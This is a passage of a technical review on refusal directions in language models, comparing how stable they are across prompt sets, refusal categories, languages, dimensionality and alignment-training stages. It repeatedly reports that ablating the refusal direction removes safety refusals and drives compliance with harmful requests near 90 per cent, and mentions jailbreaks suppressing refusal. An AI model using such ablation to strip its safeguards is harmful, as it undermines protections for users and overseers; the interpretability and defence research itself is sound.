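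Refusal directions computed from separately built prompt sets agree about as closely. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of modified models by how well their activations align with the original model's refusal direction. To check the method, Huang and colleagues built five prompt sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The mean cosine between the resulting directions was 0.939 across the ten pairs, with a range of 0.888 to 0.974. These pairs involve only five directions from one model, and they do not extend the result to other model families.

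How much the direction varies with the prompts also depends on the layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes a bootstrap with 64 resamples from 256 prompts in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The cosines stayed above 0.9 except in the early-to-middle layers of the aligned Qwen3-8B, where they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The effects of interventions were also unstable in that model's early layers. Resamples from one set share many prompts, so directions computed from fresh prompts would probably have slightly lower cosines.

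Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, define the direction differently. AnchorRep is a defence against jailbreaks that transfer from one model to another. Its refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts followed by the text of a refusal, minus the mean on the same prompts alone. Harmfulness is the same on both sides, so the contrast mostly reflects the refusal text. On Llama-3-8B, Wertheizer and colleagues varied the 15 prompts and ten refusal templates that they normally use:

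| Change | Cosine with the usual direction |
|---|---|
| New random seeds | 0.98–0.99 |
| 5 prompts | 0.98 |
| 30 prompts | 0.99 |
| 3 templates | 0.96 |
| 20 templates | 0.98 |
| Differently worded templates | 0.94 |

In both their text and their table, each change made on its own leaves the cosine at 0.94 or above. The text also gives two cosines that the table lacks, 0.995 between reruns with different seeds and a minimum of 0.85 between any two conditions. They attribute the minimum to combining fewer templates with new wording. Rewording the refusals moved the direction more than cutting the number of prompts to a third.

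Agreement drops when the prompts come from a different collection. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. This direction had a mean cosine of 0.70 with directions from their main pool, even though both contrast refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. Resampling a single collection cannot reveal this difference, just as splitting Chang and colleagues' data in half could not reveal the effect of how the prompts ended.

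### Refusals for other reasons

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of request on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that leave out information, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person. One of the seven is labeled "over-refusal", although an appendix describes its prompts as the unsafe ones from XSTest.

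Most cosines between categories were around 0.4 to 0.6, and the full range was −0.06 to 0.92. The published values average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the groups. Sampling error cannot explain the low values between categories, because repeated samples from a single category had mean cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Those within-category figures are somewhat inflated because samples can overlap. The hate-speech category has only about 50 prompts, so two samples of 32 must share many of them.

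The cosines between categories may also overstate how much the refusals have in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the means of two unrelated categories and the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the benign mean are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5 even if the categories share nothing specific to refusal. The appropriate chance level is therefore above zero. One could estimate it by taking directions from the same benign pool to sets of ordinary requests, such as recipes or translations, and computing the cosines between them.

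The differences could also come from the prompts' topics. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by subject and found that every category covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, recomputed the directions, and used them to steer Gemma. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had much smaller effects or none. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain all of the differences, but only one rewrite gives strong evidence that the directions depend on the reason for refusing.

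*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses more closely matched prompts, with 213 sets of four tested in six models. Each set has one request the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a control for each. At every layer, the activations for the two refusals were less alike than those for the two controls. A shared prompt template cannot produce that pattern, because it would make both pairs more alike.

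The usual contrast changes harmfulness and refusal together, which is part of the difficulty. Joad and colleagues separated the two by comparing refused with answered prompts, first among harmful prompts and then among benign ones. The direction from harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual direction. The direction from benign prompts had a cosine of 0.10, but it was less reliable, with a split-half agreement of 0.77. Both cosines should have been high if the usual direction reflected only the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, describes related work by Zhao and others, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal in the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

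### Similar effects from different directions

Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As they increased the strength, Gemma refused more harmful prompts but also more benign ones, until it refused almost everything. Ablation distinguished the categories much better. Removing a safety direction ended most safety refusals but left many of the others:

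| Result on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Seven safety categories | Four other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused under moderate steering | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| Benign prompts refused under the strongest steering | 98–100% | 88–97% |
| Original refusals left after removing a safety direction | 0–15% | 34–45% |

The similarity under steering is partly a ceiling effect, because the strongest steering makes the model refuse nearly every prompt. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength, where the safety directions caused far more refusals of benign prompts than the other directions did. But all 11 directions cause refusal, so the low cosine similarities between them still need an explanation.

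Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own fixed direction. They looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Some of these features recurred across categories, and others were specific to one or a few. Recombining the features closely reproduced the original refusal directions, with mean cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

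A small calculation shows how shared and specific features could produce both results. Let $c$ be a shared refusal feature, $s$ a feature of safety refusals and $n$ a feature of other refusals, all of length 1 and at right angles. The two refusal directions are

$$r_s = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_n = \frac{c+n}{\sqrt2},$$

and their cosine is 0.5. Adding either one raises the shared feature by 0.71. If later layers decide whether to refuse from $c$ alone, the two directions have the same effect on the refusal rate, while $s$ and $n$ can influence the wording. Now remove $r_s$ from the activation of each type of prompt:

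$$c+s \;\longrightarrow\; 0, \qquad c+n \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12 c + n - \tfrac12 s.$$

The safety prompt loses its entire refusal signal, but the other prompt keeps half of the shared feature, which may still be enough to cause a refusal.

The wording of the steered refusals fits this account, at least on Gemma. When Joad and colleagues steered along the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, the reason given in every refusal was the model's limitations as an AI. With the direction from incomplete requests, the reason in 76 per cent of refusals was that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker on Llama-3-8B, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

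The evidence for a large shared core is less secure. For each category, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. Any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features, compared with about 61 for random lists. They also report that 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, which is impossible because some pairs share fewer than 800. The lists may also be long enough to inflate the overlap. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the prompts, tied features fill the rest of each list, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would add the same ones every time. Shared features also need not mean the same thing in every category. When a language model labelled one shared feature using the prompts that activated it most, it described the feature as concerning harmful public communications in the combined data, but unsupported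 media formats in one category.

The ablation results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On a common test pool, removing the direction computed from the main safety category stopped only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals. Removing a direction computed from another selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 75.8 per cent, although repeated samples from that dataset had given directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two ablated directions would show whether a small difference in angle had this large effect or whether the selections differed in some other way.

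A similar problem affects a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. They report in their main results that it stopped 69.5 to 87.1 per cent of refusals in three models, and they take this as evidence of a shared component. But their detailed tables list those figures under other selections of prompts. For the mixture itself, the tables give averages of 35.0 to 45.8 per cent over five random draws. On Qwen-7B-Chat, the individual draws ranged from 16.8 to 63.8 per cent.

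### The same requests in other languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its tokens but keeps its subject. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They computed refusal directions in several languages and tested whether each direction also worked in the other languages.

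A refusal direction extracted in one language usually worked in others. Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in every language and model tested. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90 per cent in the languages where the models normally refused. A ceiling effect may again hide differences. Comparing the directions themselves gives more direct evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were roughly parallel across languages at the layers and token positions where the researchers extracted them, though the paper presents the cosines in a heatmap rather than a table.

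Yoruba was the exception, because the models often failed to refuse in it to begin with. Gemma-2-9B-IT complied with 56.6 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4 per cent in English. Adding the English direction cut the rate to 28 per cent in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages. A direction can evidently exist in a language where the model rarely uses it.

The directions can also be parallel when the two groups of prompts are poorly separated. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. They argue that weak separation helps harmful requests in other languages get past refusal. The Yoruba results fit this explanation poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German,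 but the model complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German.

The study used the same requests in every language, so it doesn't show whether harmful requests written by native speakers, on subjects that matter locally, would give the same direction. Any difference in subject between the English harmful and harmless sets also carries over into all 13 translations. The direction stayed similar across languages when the content was fixed. It moved much more across Joad and colleagues' categories, which varied the content in a single language.

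### One dimension or several

Refusal may occupy several dimensions, with each set of prompts yielding a different vector within them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this idea by searching for directions according to their effects instead of averaging activations. They trained a vector so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones and left its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

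They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles, is the set

$$\left\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

without the zero vector. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative, because reversing a basis vector could weaken refusal. They found cones with more than one dimension, and hence working directions with a cosine of 0.

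A single mechanism can produce such a cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two activation coordinates exceeds 1.5. It refuses a harmful request at (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Setting either coordinate to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. Adding 2 to either coordinate of a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. The two coordinate directions are at right angles and both pass the tests, even though refusal depends on a single sum.

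Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter requirement called representational independence. Removing one direction must not change how the model uses the other, even through effects that develop in later layers. They still found several refusal directions that met this requirement. This is stronger evidence for multiple mechanisms than the directions being at right angles, though a search that optimises for an effect may find directions that the model rarely uses on ordinary prompts. The search also relied partly on the older method, since the researchers used the difference-in-means direction to generate example answers for training.

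The trained directions had fewer side effects, which suggests that the difference in means includes material unrelated to refusal. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7.

Linear probes provide weaker evidence that refusal has several dimensions. Probes trained on the same activations with different seeds can point in different directions, but each training step changes a probe's weights only by a weighted sum of the training activations. With 240 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the random starting weights never change along at least 3,856 dimensions, unless the training method also shrinks the weights. Two probes can therefore point in different directions because their starting weights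 differed, even if refusal has only one dimension. The difference in means has no random start, so the same prompts always give the same vector.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal, using subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in two models. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was nearly enough, and adding more helped little. But three extraction methods gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well. This is compatible with concept cones, because one direction can be enough even when others would also work.

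The result was different when the models were instructed to refuse everything. Even five dimensions did not reliably control those refusals. But the comparison also changed, from harmful versus harmless prompts in the first experiment to refusing versus helpful responses to the same prompts in the second. The higher dimensionality could come from the kind of refusal, the varied wording of the responses, or both.

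Activations for mistaken refusals of harmless requests also appear to be more spread out than those for refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), they needed more principal components, the directions along which data vary most, to account for 80 per cent of the variance. A wider range of subjects among the harmless requests could produce the same result without any additional refusal mechanism.

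The number of dimensions that refusal occupies may depend on a model's training examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, linked the concentration of refusal in a few dimensions to training examples whose refusals begin in the same way. Training on refusals with more varied openings could spread the activation changes over more dimensions, and it made refusal harder to remove by ablation. If this holds for other models, both sides of the dispute could be right about different models.

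### A changing vector in a fixed model

When the weights are fixed, the refusal mechanism is the same in both measurements. Changing the prompts can only engage different parts of it or add differences unrelated to refusal. A low cosine similarity between the directions measured with two prompt sets is therefore not evidence that the mechanism is unstable. The directions could be different vectors in one stable subspace, each produced by a different kind of prompt.

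If that explanation is right, fresh prompts of the same kind should return nearly the same vector, and in Joad and colleagues' categories they do. A few dimensions should also contain most of the directions from different categories. A rough calculation from the published cosines shows that the plane spanned by the average safety direction and the average of the other four contains at least 74 per cent of the combined squared length of the 11 directions. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, as in the equilateral example, the best plane would contain 59 per cent. The 11 directions are more concentrated than that, but about a quarter of their squared length may still lie outside the plane.

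A better test would estimate a subspace from several categories, estimate it again from new prompts in the same categories, and compare the two estimates using principal angles. It would also check whether the subspace contained the direction from a category left out of both estimates. Whether different extraction methods agree is a separate question. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, introduced a quick way to find refusal subspaces in Qwen models but did not determine how they relate to those found by other methods.

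## From the pretrained model through each stage of alignment training

A refusal direction can change when the model's weights change, as well as when the prompt set does. The simplest case is a single lineage, from a base model through each stage of alignment training to the finished assistant. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so researchers usually compare directions between stages by cosine similarity, without fitting a rotation. They disagree about whether alignment training creates the refusal direction or reuses one that the base model already had.

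### The case for a new direction

The most careful measurement comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson. It computes the difference between the mean activations on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, both in the OLMo 3 7B base model and in the Instruct model that the Allen Institute trained from it. Both vectors come from layer 16, at the template token just before the assistant's turn. The base model has had no refusal training, so its vector is only a possible precursor of the refusal direction.

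The cosine between the precursor and the refusal direction was 0.155, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.147 to 0.162. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, and 95 per cent of the random directions matched to the activations' covariance had a cosine below 0.070. The two vectors are therefore related, but they are 81 degrees apart and share only 2.4 per cent of their squared length. Noise does not explain the gap, because both vectors have a split-half reliability of 0.99 and correcting for it raises the cosine only to 0.156.

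The precursor did not drift towards the refusal direction late in pretraining either. Across 13 checkpoints from the last of the base model's three training stages, its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Over the same period, its cosine with its own final state rose from 0.93 to 1. If the earliest of these precursors differed from the last only in ways unrelated to refusal, its cosine with the refusal direction would be about 0.93 × 0.155, or 0.144, which is within the observed range. But the 13 checkpoints cover only the end of pretraining, so the precursor's earlier history is unknown.

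Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the refusal direction with a three-dimensional "moral subspace", built from the differences between morally loaded and neutral text in three datasets. The subspace's cosine with its final pretrained form rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999, which the paper compares with the 0.155 for refusal. However, the 0.999 is measured between two points in pretraining, where the refusal precursor also reaches 1, while the 0.155 is measured between the base model and the aligned one. Between those two models, SFT turned the moral subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757. It is fairer to compare this 0.757 with the 0.155, and the difference is still large.

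That contrast is complicated by a difference in where the directions were measured. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, while the refusal vectors come from a single template token. Alignment training teaches a model to gather at that token the information it uses to begin its answer, which pretraining does much less to encourage. The low cosine could therefore be partly due to the token's new role rather than a change in how the model represents harmful requests. Measuring the harmful-minus-harmless difference over the words of the request, before and after alignment training, would help separate these explanations.

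Less precise results from other model families show the same pattern. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that alignment training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, under every training method tested. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Du and others, which found that post-training changed the refusal direction but kept the base model's representations of knowledge.

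### The case for inheritance

A 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They found that refusal directions taken from chat models already separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models. This suggested that alignment training connects refusal to something the base model already represents.

Studies of moral content also find that models represent much of it before alignment training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied linear probes to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of OLMo 3 7B. The probes had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones that differed by a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". According to a later paper in the same series, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), probes could read moral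 content from OLMo 2's earliest layer, and their accuracy levelled off early in pretraining. A second test, which added random noise to the activations and checked how well the probes still worked, showed that the representation kept developing after accuracy had levelled off.

These results are accuracies, not cosines, and chance for matched pairs is 50 per cent. At the earliest layer, a probe may beat chance simply by recognising words like "betrayed", although Reblitz-Richardson concludes from the study as a whole that models learn moral content from combinations of words. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five moral categories in seven base models and found separable directions for all five. However, its criteria were lenient. One required only that a direction rank a moral example above an ordinary social norm more than 55 per cent of the time, when guessing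 would give 50.

Character traits provide stronger evidence for inheritance. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character with the trait or its opposite and let the model continue the text. They used a judge model to select coherent continuations that expressed the intended character. Each persona vector is the difference between the mean activations over the continuations for the trait and those for its opposite.

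Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished Instruct model towards the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found much the same in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the aligned version.

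### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The results on each side differ in what they compare, where in the text they measure it, and what would count as chance:

| Study | What it compares | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | Refusal precursor in the base model and refusal direction in the Instruct model, at a template token | Cosine 0.155 | 0.012 on average; 0.070 at the 95th percentile of matched random directions |
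| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | Moral subspace before and after SFT, over the words of a text | Cosine 0.757 | Below 0.03 for random directions |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Persona vectors at the first usable checkpoint and at the end of pretraining, over generated text | Cosine about 0.3 | 0.012 on average |
| *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* | Moral and neutral sentences within one checkpoint | Accuracy level early in pretraining | 50 per cent |

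All three cosines are far above what random directions would give. Only the first was compared with a baseline that accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others, so the persona cosine of 0.3 may be weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

Arditi and colleagues' observation is compatible with a cosine of 0.155. Suppose the base model's difference vector has length 8. The harmful and harmless means are then 8 × 0.155 = 1.24 apart along a refusal direction whose cosine with that vector is 0.155. If activations vary along the refusal direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two groups are about four standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. A chat model's refusal direction can therefore separate the base model's harmful and harmless activations almost perfectly and still be nearly perpendicular to the base model's difference vector. A small spread is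 plausible, since activations in the aligned OLMo 3 model vary unusually little along the refusal direction, but the base model's spread would have to be measured.

The persona result measures steering effects, which cosine similarity predicts poorly. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to its later form was enough to steer the model, so a cosine of 0.155 does not prove that the refusal precursor has no effect. An equivalent test would add the base model's refusal vector to the aligned model and check whether the aligned model refuses more often. One reason to expect traits and refusal to differ is that pretraining text contains many cruel and flattering characters, but few assistants declining a request at a fixed point in a chat template.

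*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also tests how much refusal depends on the inherited moral content. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements, and copied activations from one request of a pair into the other as OLMo 3 processed it. Restricted to 16 moral directions, the copy reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal. For refusal, three moral directions reproduced 27 per cent of the effect, and a single direction for harmfulness reproduced 33 per cent.

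On these figures, about three quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo 3 lies outside the moral directions, so early moral knowledge is weak evidence that refusal is inherited. The sample is small, and the paper's 95 per cent interval for the gap between judgement and refusal, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. The result was also different in Llama 3.1 8B, where the moral directions carried 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent on judgement.

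The evidence fits the idea that the base model already represents harmfulness, and that alignment training adds a refusal direction, located where the answer begins, that uses this representation. If so, both sides are right, one about harmfulness and the other about refusal. A monitor for harmful content might then carry over from the base model to the aligned one, but a refusal direction computed in the base model would be of little use.

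### The released checkpoints, stage by stage

Labunets compared five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to find the stage at which a working refusal direction appears: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, an intermediate reinforcement learning checkpoint and the final Instruct model. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and removing its difference vector changed almost nothing. The four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction reduced refusals in all of them. From SFT onwards, the direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's across layers, and its length changed little.

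The result for the base model was nearly inevitable, since ablation cannot remove refusals that a model does not make. Labunets acknowledges that the base model could have another refusal mechanism that this method misses. The comparison also cannot show that SFT is more able than other training methods to produce the direction. The stages differ in their data, objective and length, and SFT came first, so any first stage with enough refusals in it might have produced the direction.

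Later training changed the refusal direction's effect more than its orientation. Removing the direction reduced refusals much less after SFT than after DPO or reinforcement learning, even though the vectors were nearly parallel. OLMo 3 shows a similar difference between orientation and effect. Its moral subspace rotated during SFT, then stayed in place through DPO and every step of reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the OLMo 3 checkpoints with the base model's persona vectors and found that the effect of SFT varied by trait. Steering weakened mostly at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning weakened it little further.

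Refusal directions can also survive further training when a model has several of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that gives a model multiple refusal directions, so that disabling one does not disable refusal. The researchers identified directions at different points in training, then tested them in the final checkpoints of three Llama and Gemma models. In each model, four to six of the directions could individually push compliance with benign requests below 80 per cent, and seven or eight remained more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones.

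### Stable rank and the first word of a refusal

Labunets measures how concentrated refusal is by its stable rank. Take the activation for each harmful request, subtract the mean activation for harmless ones, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $\Delta H$. The average row is the refusal direction. The stable rank measures how nearly all the rows lie along one line:

$$\mathrm{sr}(\Delta H) = \frac{\|\Delta H\|_F^2}{\|\Delta H\|_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

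If every request shifts the activation in the same direction, the stable rank is 1. If 60 requests shift it by equal amounts in 60 perpendicular directions, the stable rank is 60. Small singular values count fully toward ordinary rank but barely change stable rank, so a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a rank of 3 and a stable rank of 1.02. For sets of 60 harmful prompts in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the stable rank was around 1 to 3.

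The gradient of the training loss suggests why refusals that begin with the same word would keep the stable rank low. Let $r$ be the first token of a refusal, $w_r$ the vector that the output layer uses to score that token, and $p$ the model's current probabilities for all tokens. The gradient of the SFT loss on that token, with respect to the last layer's activation $h$, is

$$\nabla_h \ell = Wp - w_r,$$

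where $Wp$ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by probability. Training lowers the loss by moving activations roughly against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", the activations for all harmful requests receive a push towards the same vector.

Stable rank can also measure how varied the refusals' first tokens are. Each refusal becomes a matrix row with a single 1 in the column for its first token. The squared singular values of this matrix are the counts of each first token, so its stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common first token. Eighty refusals that all begin with "I" give 1, and four openings used 20 times each give 4. When one opening dominates, rare alternatives raise the stable rank only slightly. If 60 of the 80 refusals begin with "I" and the other 20 all begin differently, it is 80/60, or about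 1.33.

Labunets tested the idea in three ways. The first test kept the model and the 80 harmful prompts fixed and varied the number of different openings in the paired refusals from 1 to 16. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients at the last layer, and the increase carried back to the middle of the network, where the stable rank was about 2.3 times as high. In the second test, prompt sets whose dataset refusals had more varied openings also produced a higher stable rank in $\Delta H$, and removing the refusal direction had less effect on those sets. The prompts also differed between sets, so their subjects could be partly responsible.

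In the third test, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings in equal proportions, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and their refusals were harder to remove with a single direction. This is the best of the three tests because only the refusals differed between copies. But it covers one small model that had already learned to refuse, and its training differed greatly from a full alignment run with thousands of harmful requests.

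The theory also gives a less complete account of where the direction comes from. In seven sets of prompts, Labunets took small training steps towards a refusal's first token and found that the main axis of the resulting activation changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. Random directions at this model's width of 2,048 would average about 0.02. But the experiment started from the Instruct model, so it shows only that more refusal training moves activations along the existing direction. Showing that such training created the direction would require repeating the same steps in the base model.

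If the theory is right, stable rank should also affect how well a refusal direction replicates. The average shift in activations is nearly the same for any sample of harmful requests if they all shift the activations the same way, but it depends more on which requests the researcher includes if the model opens its refusals differently for different requests. Training on varied refusals might therefore make a model harder to tamper with but make its refusal direction less reproducible across prompt sets.

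### One base model, three training methods

In released checkpoints, the effect of each training method cannot be separated from the effect of its place in the sequence. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* avoids this problem by fine-tuning all the weights of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, separately with each of three methods. The first is plain SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, trains the model to write out its reasoning about whether a request is safe before answering. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines the SFT loss on the preferred answer with a term that raises that answer's odds relative to a rejected one. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model. The researchers computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

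In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. How close they came depended on the layer:

| Model | Where the directions came closer together | Cosine when resampling prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | All three methods in layers 13–21; SFT and ORPO then fell slowly from 0.80 to 0.72 | Above 0.9 |
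| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Only SFT and ORPO, in the middle layers | Above 0.9, but 0.7–0.8 in early to middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Weakest of the three models | Above 0.9 |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the cosine between two methods, because their directions can hardly match more closely than repeated estimates from a single model. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between SFT and ORPO is below this limit. Even if each direction had a reliability of only 0.9, correcting for noise would raise their cosine to between 0.80 and 0.89. In Qwen's early and middle layers, the limit is so low that a cosine of 0.75 between two methods could come from identical directions.

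The study has one run per method for each model, so some of the difference between SFT and ORPO could be ordinary variation between training runs. Resampling prompts does not measure that variation, but training the SFT model again with a new seed would give a baseline for it. The training data also differed more than the paper's description of a matched comparison suggests. The SFT data had 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used a set of 11,179 prompts.

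The position of reasoning-augmented SFT is the most consistent finding, but it may partly reflect when the model decides to refuse. Gemma and Qwen models trained this way begin their responses with reasoning, whether the request is harmful or harmless. If the researchers measured just before the response begins, as is usual, the next token was the same for both kinds of request, and the direction could not contain the difference between "I cannot" and a helpful opening. According to Labunets, that difference makes up a large part of an ordinary refusal direction. Timing is probably not the whole explanation, because the Llama model's direction also differed, even though that model often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning. Measuring again at the end of the reasoning would test the effect of timing.

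Similar directions did not mean similar behaviour. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that presents requests both directly and in jailbreak form:

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

In every model, SFT and ORPO have the most similar directions of any pair, yet their results differ the most. This may be partly because cosine similarity ignores length. Two models can share a direction but differ in how far a harmful request moves their activations along it. In Gemma, the refusal vector from ORPO became unusually long in the late layers, relative to the size of the activations.

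### Does SFT move directions further than preference training?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared SFT with what they call reward optimization, which was DPO in their controlled experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy. For each behaviour, they selected the MLP units that best predicted it and found the subspace in which those units' activations varied most when the behaviour occurred. They then measured how far training moved that subspace from its position in the base model.

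After SFT, the average overlap with the base model's subspace was 0.745 and the mean principal angle was 25 degrees. After DPO, the overlap was 0.939 and the angle was 7.6 degrees. Chance overlap is higher here than in the full residual stream because the comparison uses only 26 selected units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. In the base model, nine dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance in repetition. If the subspace has nine dimensions, two random subspaces would overlap by 9/26, or 0.35. For sycophancy, the figure is 8/92, or 0.09. The overlaps after SFT and DPO were both well above these levels.

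DPO started from the base model in this comparison, so its smaller effect cannot come from following SFT. When DPO followed SFT, it did not restore the subspace. For repetition, the overlap with the base model fell further, from about 0.70 to 0.60.

DPO may have moved the subspace less than SFT did simply because it changed the behaviour less. On one of the paper's two measures of sycophancy, the DPO model trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and the one trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.342, while the corresponding SFT models scored 0.886 and 0.442. On the other measure, the DPO models scored 0.474 and 0.436, and the SFT models scored 0.646 and 0.330. A fairer test would compare checkpoints at which SFT and DPO had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

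Nobody has yet run this comparison for refusal with DPO alone. The closest result is from *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, where ORPO moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three models. ORPO includes the SFT loss, so this result does not contradict Wang, Yang and colleagues, and we can't tell from it which part of the objective moved the direction.

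## What later fine-tuning does to the refusal direction

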